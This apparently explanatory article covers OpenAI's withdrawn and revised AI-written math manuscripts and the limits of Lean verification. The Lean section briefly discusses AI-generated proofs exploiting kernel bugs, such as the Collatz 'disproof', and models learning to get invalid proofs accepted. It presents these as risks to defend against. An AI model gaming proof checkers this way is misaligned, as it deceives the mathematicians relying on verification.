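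The wrong sign also helped the argument by producing the zero it needed. If the model had instead turned a true zero into −2n, the theorem would not have applied, and the model would probably have looked for the reason. Mistakes that remain in a finished proof therefore tend to be ones that make the proof work. Human mathematicians have the same problem, and they usually guard against it by being most suspicious of a calculation when everything cancels.

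OpenAI did not formalize the manuscript's argument in Lean. Doing so would have exposed the mistake, because applying the classical theorem in Lean requires a proof that the count is zero, and no such proof exists under the manuscript's definitions.

The arguments in the two K3 manuscripts may be sound apart from the borrowed construction. If they correctly prove that a construction of this kind would imply the results about K3 surfaces, a repair to the eightfolds manuscript could restore all three papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error led to the withdrawal of three papers, according to 金融界.

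### Who found the error

OpenAI did not say who found the error, and the finder is still unknown.

The eightfolds manuscript is one of the oldest in the collection. It is dated 18 September, 18 days before the release, whereas the model wrote up some of the others in the last two days. OpenAI's own checks either missed the error during those 18 days or did not reach it.

On 11 September, a week before the date on the manuscript, 凤凰网 repeated a rumour that OpenAI was close to verifying a proof of the Hodge conjecture. Later that month, Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, also reported that the company was close to a second Millennium Prize. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts covering only special cases of the conjecture, and it withdrew three of those manuscripts.

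The error came to light within a day of the release, and either an outside mathematician or OpenAI could have found it in that time. Hundreds of specialists could read the manuscript once it was released, and those who work on Weil classes would have gone to it first. OpenAI was also still checking the collection. The update that withdrew the three manuscripts added six new Lean formalizations, according to 网易, and a person or a model working on those could have found the wrong sign. If OpenAI's own process caught the error, that would be some evidence that it can catch others, while a catch by an outsider would be evidence that the process missed at least one error in a prominent result.

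### What happened to the claims

All three withdrawal notices say that OpenAI was withdrawing the proof and that the statement itself might still be true. An error in a proof, such as a wrong sign, does not show that the statement is false. Each of the three statements follows from the Hodge conjecture, so a counterexample to any of them would also disprove the conjecture and settle a Millennium Prize Problem. The original texts are still online, so other mathematicians can look for useful ideas in them.

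*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the collection's new methods, also from October, still treats the eightfolds manuscript as withdrawn. Someone could repair the manuscript by changing the construction so that the count really is zero, replacing the classical theorem with one that doesn't need the zero, or proving the result by another method. Correcting the sign alone would not be enough, because the present argument fails with the correct sign.

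The three manuscripts belonged to result family 032, which OpenAI had named after its Hodge and Kuga–Satake results for all projective K3 surfaces (those that polynomial equations can describe). The withdrawals removed those results, and OpenAI then renamed the family after a different one, “Rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties”.

That result concerns abelian varieties with complex multiplication, or CM, which have as much symmetry as an abelian variety can have. The elliptic curve that comes from a square is the simplest kind of example. The Hodge structure of an abelian variety divides its classes by how many coordinates z and z̄ they involve. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) defines an abelian variety as being of CM type if this structure splits into one-dimensional pieces when a suitable larger set of numbers is allowed as coefficients. Questions about Hodge classes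 then become questions about combinations of the pieces.

A CM type is a choice of one item from each of several pairs, which can be written as a row of +1s and −1s. *What the Machine Invented* reports that the manuscript's proof reduces every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to a single relation between four such rows, v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄. For example, the rows (+1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, +1) add up to (0, 2, 0). Swapping their first entries gives (−1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1), which have the same sum. The proof uses chains of swaps between two rows to get from one arrangement to another, so it only has to deal with the geometry of one basic relation.

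The proof of the CM theorem uses none of the other papers in the family, although they use the theorem. The CM manuscript doesn't cite the eightfolds manuscript, according to *What the Machine Invented*. There had been good reason to worry that the theorem would fail too, because Yves André showed in 1992 that all Hodge classes on CM abelian varieties come from Weil classes of a general kind, so a proof might well have used a result like the one in the eightfolds manuscript. OpenAI's update changed only the references in the CM manuscript, 网易 reported.

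The CM theorem still proves part of the withdrawn claim. Some of the abelian eightfolds that carry Weil classes have complex multiplication, and the theorem shows that the Weil classes on those are algebraic. These eightfolds are spread densely among the others, as fractions are among all numbers, but most of the eightfolds don't have complex multiplication, just as most numbers aren't fractions. Mathematicians can't simply extend the result from the CM eightfolds to the rest, because the algebraic shapes on neighbouring CM eightfolds may be unrelated.

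The theorem would also imply part of the Tate conjecture, an arithmetic counterpart of the Hodge conjecture that applies to varieties over number systems other than the complex numbers. J. S. Milne showed in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties would imply the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by 7.

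By November, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* listed the CM case and this consequence as proved. That is a good sign, because people who write about neighbouring problems have a strong interest in knowing which theorems they can rely on. But it is weaker evidence than a detailed check. The paper's new theorem concerns different varieties and uses Markman's result on fourfolds, so listing the CM theorem didn't require checking every step of its proof.

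The CM proof had no Lean version when *What the Machine Invented* described it, and people were finding it hard to check. On 28 November, the Russian newspaper Век used it in *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026) as the main example of an AI proof that specialists often can't verify and don't always understand. Unlike the three manuscripts, the CM theorem has not been withdrawn, but human readers or a later formalization would still have to find any error of the same kind.

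## What else was corrected, and how were the corrections recorded?

When OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October, it also revised fourteen others and updated the references in thirteen more. In total, it withdrew or changed 30 manuscripts, about 4% of the collection, within a day of releasing them. Reference updates normally don't change the mathematics. They are needed when, for instance, a cited paper has a new title or is no longer valid. OpenAI changed only the references in the manuscript on CM abelian varieties.

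### The fourteen revisions

According to 金融界, OpenAI repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced one outdated citation in the fourteen revised manuscripts.

If OpenAI repaired a proof, the theorem is unchanged, so anyone who used only the theorem is unaffected. Anyone who used a step from the proof has to check that the repaired version still contains it. A corrected statement is more serious, because anyone who quoted the original theorem may have quoted something false.

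Clarifying an assumption falls somewhere between the two. The rule “if ab = ac, then b = c” is correct for numbers as long as a is not zero, and most people who use it never think about the exception. But anyone who had applied it with a = 0 would have to start again. Similarly, a theorem with an unstated assumption that a space has no boundary is harmless until somebody uses it on a space that has one.

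Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), a French news report, found that two families of results contain ten of the seventeen manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised. One family is about minimal models of Kähler manifolds, which are spaces with complex coordinates and a matching way to measure areas. A minimal model is, roughly, the simplest version of such a space, which geometers reach by shrinking away pieces it doesn't need. The other family is about Lipschitz heights. (A Lipschitz map never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor.) The three withdrawn manuscripts all belonged to the Hodge family, so these two families account for ten of the fourteen revisions.

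Manuscripts in a family often share definitions and rely on each other, so one vague assumption in an early manuscript can force changes in all the later ones. The ten revisions may therefore come from only two or three separate mistakes. They are also weak evidence that the model is worse at geometry than at other subjects, because after a single day the list of corrections partly reflects which manuscripts people had checked.

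### Donaldson's question

One revised manuscript concerns a question that the British mathematician Simon Donaldson asked in 2006 about two ways of measuring a four-dimensional space.

The first ingredient is a symplectic form, which gives a signed area to the parallelogram between any two small arrows at the same point, with the sign changing if the arrows are swapped. Every arrow must span a nonzero area with at least one other arrow, and the areas over the surface of any small ball must add up to zero. The second ingredient is an almost complex structure, usually called J, which gives every arrow a quarter turn, so applying it twice reverses the arrow.

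A symplectic form tames J if every arrow and its quarter turn span a positive area. It is compatible with J if, in addition, the area of a parallelogram stays the same when you give both its arrows a quarter turn.

For example, suppose four-dimensional space has coordinates x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂, and J turns the x₁ direction into the y₁ direction and the x₂ direction into the y₂ direction. One form adds the signed areas of a parallelogram's shadows on the x₁y₁ and x₂y₂ planes. This form is compatible with J. A second form also adds the signed area of the shadow on the x₁x₂ plane. It still tames J, because the extra term is never large enough to make the area between an arrow and its quarter turn negative. But it isn't compatible with J, because unit arrows along x₁ and x₂ span an area of 1, and after a quarter turn they point along y₁ and y₂ and span an area of 0.

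We can try to fix this by averaging each parallelogram's area before and after the quarter turn, but the average may not be a symplectic form. In the example, both areas become 1/2. The average always passes the compatibility test at each point, and it still gives a positive area to every arrow and its quarter turn. If J varies from point to point, however, the averaged areas over the surface of a small ball may no longer add up to zero, as a symplectic form requires.

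Donaldson asked whether some other compatible form must exist whenever a taming form does, on any four-dimensional space that is finite in extent and has no edge. Mathematicians had already shown that it must when a number called b⁺ equals 1. This number counts, roughly, the independent classes of surfaces that cross a shifted copy of themselves a positive number of times. It is 1 for the complex projective plane but 3 for the four-dimensional version of a doughnut, so the question was still open for many familiar spaces.

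The main theorem in OpenAI's manuscript on the question is proved in Lean, and the revision left it unchanged. The manuscript had also made a stronger side claim, which turned out to be false in general. OpenAI restricted that claim to fewer cases and added a counterexample to the general version.

The same thing can happen with much simpler mathematics. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by 8. Suppose a paper proved this and added that the remainder is also 1 when you divide by 24. That is true for 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose squares are 25, 49, 121 and 169, but not for 3, whose square, 9, leaves a remainder of 9. The author could limit the second claim to odd numbers that aren't multiples of 3, where it is true, and mention 3 as the counterexample, without changing the theorem about 8, which doesn't depend on that claim.

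The general side claim in the Donaldson manuscript is definitely false, whereas the theorems in the three withdrawn papers may still be true. OpenAI kept the Donaldson manuscript because it still had its main theorem without the side claim, and withdrew the other three because their errors left their main theorems unproved. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of how many false statements the collection contained.

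The Lean proof could not have caught this error because it covered only the main theorem. Anyone who uses a lemma or remark from a formalized manuscript still has to check whether the formal proof includes it.

### The record after 7 October

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues gave the same totals of three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired manuscripts. They considered that number of repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. 金融界 reported that the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend suspected people would find more errors.

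Human mathematicians also make repairs like the one to the Donaldson manuscript. Around 1999, while lecturing on a paper from the early 1990s, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that one of its key lemmas was wrong and could not be fixed. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every use people had made of the original, and the corrected argument was published in 2006. OpenAI made its repairs in a day, but partly because it had not done the months of checking that an author usually does before posting.

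On the day of the update, Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, from King's College London and the University of Cambridge, reported two differences between the text of OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, according to Actu Alt Plus. OpenAI had released that paper separately from the October collection, so their report doesn't add to the collection's number of corrections.

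Many manuscripts had problems that a list of mathematical errors would leave out. By 24 October, complaints about unclear writing and missing citations had led to a volunteer project to rewrite the papers. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited anyone in mathematics to join. A rewritten paper in another repository can help readers a great deal, but it also gives them another version to keep track of.

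### How a correction reaches readers

OpenAI lists the changes in a file called history.md, next to the manuscripts on GitHub. Each withdrawn manuscript also has a notice in its own folder that explains the gap in the proof. This helps the many readers who follow a link straight to one paper and never open the list of changes. The original texts are still available, so readers can compare the notice with the failed argument.

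The announcement also identified the two manuscripts that had relied on the faulty construction. Readers need that information because results in the collection can depend on one another. For example, one manuscript is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the collection that nobody had confirmed. If either failed, the proof would lose its support, as the K3 manuscripts did.

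OpenAI can trace these connections within its repository, but tracing them in other people's papers is much harder. Leech and colleagues found four manuscripts in the collection that cite the one on the zeta function, and they also link to a follow-up paper from outside the collection. Outside authors have to notice for themselves if something they cited changes.

### Withdrawals, retractions and revisions

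Mathematics has two established ways to take back a paper. Mathematicians can withdraw a preprint from arXiv, the free website where most of them post their work, and a journal can retract an article it has published.

| | OpenAI withdrawal | arXiv withdrawal | Journal retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | Usually the authors, sometimes arXiv's staff | The editors, even if the authors object |
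| What stays visible | The notice and the original text | A notice and all earlier versions | Usually the article, marked as retracted, and a notice |
| Who answers for the proof | OpenAI as a company | The authors | The authors, while the journal answers for its review |

Revisions also have equivalents in ordinary publishing. On arXiv, authors upload a new numbered version, and the old one stays available. A journal can't replace an article this way, so it publishes a separate correction. Both are common, and neither implies that the main result was wrong.

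OpenAI's procedure most resembles an arXiv withdrawal, except that OpenAI controls the archive. Authors can't remove an old version from arXiv once it is public, but the owner of a GitHub repository can delete files, rewrite their history or take down the whole repository. OpenAI has promised to keep earlier versions, and anyone can download a copy in case it doesn't. But a mathematician who cites a manuscript today is relying on the company to keep that promise for decades.

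Journal retractions also spread further than notices on GitHub, which mostly reach people who return to the repository. Databases collect retractions, and some reference-management software shows a warning next to a retracted article.

OpenAI's notices were fast and specific, while journals can be extremely slow to publish corrections. Human authors also don't always agree that they made a mistake. In a 1998 paper, Carlos Simpson argued that a published theorem by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky was false. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013, so for fifteen years readers had to decide for themselves which paper was right.

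If an outside expert thought a proof in OpenAI's collection was wrong and OpenAI thought it was right, no editor could settle the disagreement. OpenAI said at the release that it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community, which could let someone other than OpenAI decide.

OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny and feedback, and that the process is iterative, as it is for other research manuscripts, according to 金融界. The comparison is fair about how often papers change, but many of these manuscripts may have no author who can explain a doubtful step. Staff can give a reader's objection to a model and ask for a repair, but someone still has to judge whether the repair works.

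OpenAI can still take responsibility as a publisher does, by correcting the record promptly and explaining what changed. Mathematicians normally expect more from an author. Under arXiv's rules, an AI tool can't be an author, and every human author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. To post the 722 manuscripts there, OpenAI would have needed people willing to put their own names on them.

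## What does a Lean proof guarantee?

A computer can check a proof even if nobody can vouch for it, and OpenAI posted Lean code with many of the manuscripts for this purpose. If the code passes every test, the theorem it states is true, with more certainty than refereeing can give. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the code states the same theorem as the paper.

### How Lean checks a proof

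Lean is one of several languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason to use the language. Mathlib defines standard objects such as prime numbers, groups and integrals, and proves theorems about them. A new proof can build on these, much as a paper can cite a textbook. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the library had 2.5 million lines by October.

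Every object in Lean has a type, written after a colon, so `3 : ℕ` means that 3 is a natural number. Proofs work the same way, and `h : P` means that h is a proof of the statement P. *Lean 4 for mathematicians* (Alonso, 2026), a guide for teachers, sums this up as “A theorem is a type; a proof is a term”, where a term is any expression that Lean can assign a type to. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. Ordinary programming languages do something similar when they reject code that multiplies a number by a word.

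Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces p and q, which can be any two propositions. The second line is the assumption that h is a proof of "p and q". The third line is the conclusion, "q and p". Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement, and the last line is the proof. `h.right` is the half of h that proves q, `h.left` is the half that proves p, and `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given. The result has the type `q ∧ p`, as the third line requires. If you wrote `h.left` before `h.right`, the result would have the type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would reject it.

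The kernel makes this comparison. People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They give Lean commands called tactics, such as "split the goal in two", and Lean builds the term from them. For the theorem above, the tactic `grind` can find the whole proof by itself, as *Lean (proof assistant)* shows. The result is no less reliable if a tactic has bugs or a model chose the tactics by trial and error, because the kernel checks the finished term.

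Proofs also start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets us treat related objects as the same, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians use all three ideas without comment. But an author can also add a new axiom in one line, even if it is false or is the theorem they were supposed to prove.

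An author can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then shows a warning but doesn't stop, and later theorems can use the unproved one. This is useful for planning a long proof and filling in the steps later, but it means a file can run to the end without proving its main theorem.

### Does the code compile, without gaps or extra axioms?

On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena Project, his blog that helps mathematicians learn Lean. The post lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it: does it compile, does it really prove the theorem it states, does it take advantage of a bug in the kernel, and is that theorem the same as the one written in ordinary language? Buzzard wrote that for many of OpenAI's manuscripts nobody had yet answered all four, although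 nothing prevented anyone from doing so and he had no reason to think the manuscripts would fail.

These are stricter tests than people usually apply to their own Lean code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which trick the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a precaution and doesn't mean AI proofs are usually fraudulent. A person normally wants a valid proof, but a model that has learned to get its proofs accepted might find a way to get an invalid one accepted.

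To compile the code, you run Lean on all the files, and the kernel checks every theorem in them. Buzzard advises doing this in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete your files. Large proofs can also need too much memory to compile on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

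Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. After reading Buzzard's post, the people behind Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages are written by an AI model, used his questions to check the site's 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had changed them. Both were easy to fix without changing the theorems. So if code from October fails to compile next year, the most likely reason is that Lean has changed, and the reader should try again with the version the author used.

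Code that compiles may still contain a `sorry` or an added axiom. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom and any `sorry` that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gaps of this kind.

This test deals with a problem in ordinary papers. The two withdrawn K3 manuscripts relied on a construction from another manuscript, and the construction turned out not to work. Anyone who uses a borrowed result in a Lean proof must prove it, add it as an axiom, or include it as an assumption in the theorem, and readers can see it in each case. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) was willing to accept an axiom that isolates an important earlier result too hard to formalize, but thought that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

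Readers also need to check a theorem's assumptions, because they don't appear in the list of axioms. Rute warned that assumptions placed before a theorem can contradict each other. Suppose a file introduces a number n that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any claim about n follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of a true but useless theorem.

A tool called comparator takes two files, a challenge containing the theorem with a `sorry` where the proof should be, and a solution. The user also gives a list of permitted axioms, according to ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*. The tool then checks that the solution proves exactly the theorem in the challenge and uses only those axioms. The user therefore doesn't need to read the solution, which may be thousands of times longer than the challenge.

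OpenAI's repository has a folder of these challenge files. A search for “sorry” will find matches there, but they don't indicate gaps in the proofs, as noze pointed out about the August release. But OpenAI supplied both the challenges and the solutions. Comparator can confirm that they match, but a person still has to read each challenge and decide whether it states the right theorem.

### The bug that “disproved” the Collatz conjecture

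All of this relies on the kernel being correct. In July 2026, it wasn't.

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and appeared to disprove the conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything can be proved from False, so one could have used the same trick to prove the Collatz conjecture, or that 2 = 1.

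de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. In Lean, you define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. Some definitions are nested. For example, a tree may consist of a list of smaller trees, so the definition of a tree contains lists of the type being defined. The kernel handled these definitions by generating a simpler helper type. If a nested part had a parameter that none of the ways of building the object used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression could go there unnoticed, and from it one could derive False.

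Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The bug was hard to trigger by accident because Lean's front end, which processes normal code before passing it to the kernel, would have caught the invalid expression. The file had to send its definition directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected banning such direct access. Someone who wants to cheat can bypass the front end in other ways, such as by writing compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to be able to reject bad definitions on its own.

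More worryingly, a second checker had also accepted the proof. Lean users can export a proof and run it through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked what the official kernel missed, but people were using a week-old version with a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. The Collatz proof was built to exploit both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

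Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, drew on this to argue that Lean puts too much into its kernel, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) on his blog, Machine Logic. Lean also stores a full term for every proof so that other programs can check it. Paulson compared this practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

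That criticism was fair on 30 July but was soon out of date. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI that specializes in cybersecurity, and they found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, according to de Moura's postmortem of 1 August. Two kernels written by different people in different languages will rarely both have bugs that the same proof can exploit, though it happened in July.

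Lean 4.35.0, which de Moura announced in October, comes with four additional kernels and a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs a project through all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so few projects have a good reason to skip this check.

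Con-leche isn't perfect either. Its correctness proof covers the checking program, but a computer runs a compiled version, and Lean's compiler could have a bug. Breitner therefore also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler. The official Lean kernel checked the correctness proof, which also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Practically all of mathematics makes the same assumption, and one like it is unavoidable because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

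Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. People who write Lean usually look for the blue check marks that appear next to a proved theorem. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, produced those marks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long by using a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The check marks are fine for someone working on their own honest proof, but a sceptical reader of someone else's code should export the proof and run it through other kernels.

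It is probably very unlikely that any of OpenAI's October proofs exploits a bug in Lean. The developers had fixed the Collatz bug about two months before OpenAI released the collection. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had told it to. That is one expert's experience, and agents have cheated in other settings. A worried reader could resolve nearly all of the doubt by rerunning the proofs through several current kernels.

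Six kernels accepted all 26 files on the website, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This suggests that readers should worry less about kernel errors than about people drawing the wrong conclusion from code that passes every mechanical test. The files are small and have no connection to OpenAI, so the rate doesn't show how common the problem is in the October collection.

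### Are the definitions the standard ones?

A formal statement can look right and mean something else if one of its words has an unusual definition. A short example on Lean's home page defines a prime as a number greater than 1 with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself, then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor.

Suppose the definition of a prime left out "greater than 1". There are no numbers strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 would count as a prime. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem that every number has a prime factor would become trivial. The theorem's statement would look the same, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it, because the theorem is true under that definition.

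Readers can mostly avoid this problem when a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, which human experts have checked carefully. They then only need to confirm that the project uses an unaltered copy of Mathlib. The problem remains when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, as it does for the Hodge conjecture. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the conjecture's statement, without any proof, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. This is probably one reason the three withdrawn manuscripts on the conjecture had no Lean version.

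Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom recently formalized a proof of it. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were correct was that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

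The fact that the proof compiles is evidence that the sporadic groups are defined correctly. If one of them were defined incorrectly, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it would compile. But compiling is only evidence against mistakes that make a statement false. If a definition were so loose that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would become easier to prove, as happened with the faulty definition of a prime.

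### Is the statement the paper's theorem?

Even with perfect definitions, someone can state the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because it can be well formed without being true, but any attempt to prove it would fail. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake at once.

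Buzzard found a much simpler mismatch in the October collection. About 290 results came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In some cases it proved only intermediate results. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression was that the company published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished and included what it had. This is reasonable, since a partial check is better than none, but readers can easily assume that any result that comes with Lean code has been proved in Lean.

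His example is a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960 and concerns singular points, such as a crossing or a sharp tip on a curve or surface. The multiplicity of a point is a whole number that measures how singular it is. If a curve passes through the origin, its multiplicity there is the degree of the lowest-degree term in its equation. In y = x², that term is y, so the multiplicity is 1 and the curve is smooth at the origin. In y² = x³, which has a sharp tip called a cusp, the lowest-degree term is y², so the multiplicity is 2.

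The Swedish mathematician Christer Lech conjectured that when a map from one space to another is flat, every point of the first space has at least the multiplicity of the point it lands on. Flatness is a technical condition that roughly requires the set of points landing on a given point to change without sudden jumps as that point moves. For example, if you slide the curve with the cusp along a straight line, it sweeps out a surface with a sharp edge. Projecting this surface back onto the original curve is a flat map that sends each point on the edge to the cusp. The points on the edge have multiplicity 2, the same as the cusp. If the conjecture is true, no flat map sends a point of multiplicity 2 to one of multiplicity 3.

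OpenAI's manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture in every dimension and for every number system it covers. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard called this an impressive achievement in itself, but it doesn't prove the full conjecture, just as proving Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 3 wouldn't prove it for every n.

Lean code can prove a corollary without proving the theorem that the corollary comes from. A corollary is usually weaker than the theorem, so it may have a separate and easier proof. It may also follow from some other result in the paper. Readers can rely on the code only for the theorems it states. Lech's conjecture therefore still depends on the written proof, which people have to check.

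The mathematician who posts on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Buzzard's figures and believed that the Lean code for the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis was another such case. The homotopy hypothesis is about describing the shapes of spaces in purely algebraic terms. Buzzard named only one of the 38, so he may well have already counted this one.

As with the Donaldson manuscript, Lean code sometimes covers the main claim but not the rest. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, which required only one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the six papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, while the Lean proof covers one.

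Even when the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem, the written proof may be wrong. A model that translates a proof into Lean can repair a faulty step or replace the argument with a different one, and the result will compile. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's September result, where they found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The theorem is still true, because Lean checked a proof of it, but the written steps need separate checking.

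Mathematical writing is often ambiguous, and an author may rely on the reader to see which meaning is intended. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving such ambiguities correctly in every possible text is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so no program can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. But people can tell whether many particular programs will stop, and the limit on translation is likewise much less of a problem for a reader with a single paper, who only needs to understand one statement and can ask an expert if it is unclear.

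### A short statement that is easy to check

OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function, which rules out zeros in part of the strip, has none of these problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, `riemannZeta`, so there is little room for trickery. A number theorist can learn to read those nine lines of Lean in an afternoon, and can then know that the theorem is true without reading the 199-page paper.

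Mathlib's definition gives the zeta function an ordinary number as its value at s = 1, where the function is actually infinite, because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. (For the same reason, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean.) The number is about −0.98, so the theorem is unaffected. If it were zero, the function would have an artificial zero in the region the theorem is about. People who use Mathlib know about such conventions, but a private definition could contain one that nobody has thought about.

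Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the check and published the files. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by 19 October human experts had worked through the written proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The two kinds of checking catch different errors. The experts would probably have noticed a misread definition, and the kernel would have rejected an algebra mistake on page 120.

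Anthropic's far larger proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November had the same advantage. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so the 17 million lines of new code had to prove a statement that Anthropic had not written. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the tests that Sutherland ran on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. He also found that 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

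The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that their checks correspond to Buzzard's four questions. So people can test even an enormous proof in about a day if they care enough about the result. OpenAI's collection is harder to check because it contains hundreds of results, most of them much less famous, and many have formal statements that only a few specialists could judge.

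### How many of the manuscripts have a Lean proof?

Published figures for Lean coverage range from about 60% to about 42%. They differ mostly because they count different things.

The figure of about 60% is a share of result families (about 223 of 372). In the *OpenAI Math Collection*, a family gets a Lean badge if the repository contains a formalization for it, so a family of three manuscripts can have a badge even if two of them have no Lean code.

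Buzzard's “around 45%” is the share of the original 722 manuscripts (about 325) that have some Lean code, whatever that code proves. The 42% figure is OpenAI's 300 formalized top-line results divided by the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. Leech and colleagues described these 300 as having complete Lean certificates but noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

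A month later, Buzzard looked more closely, starting from about 290 results, or 40% of the manuscripts. It isn't clear why this is lower than his 45%, but it is close to the number of formalizations on the day of the release, which was 294 if the 300 includes the six OpenAI added the next day. Subtracting the 38 with the wrong statement from Buzzard's 290 leaves about 252, or 35% of the manuscripts.

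| Share | What it counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
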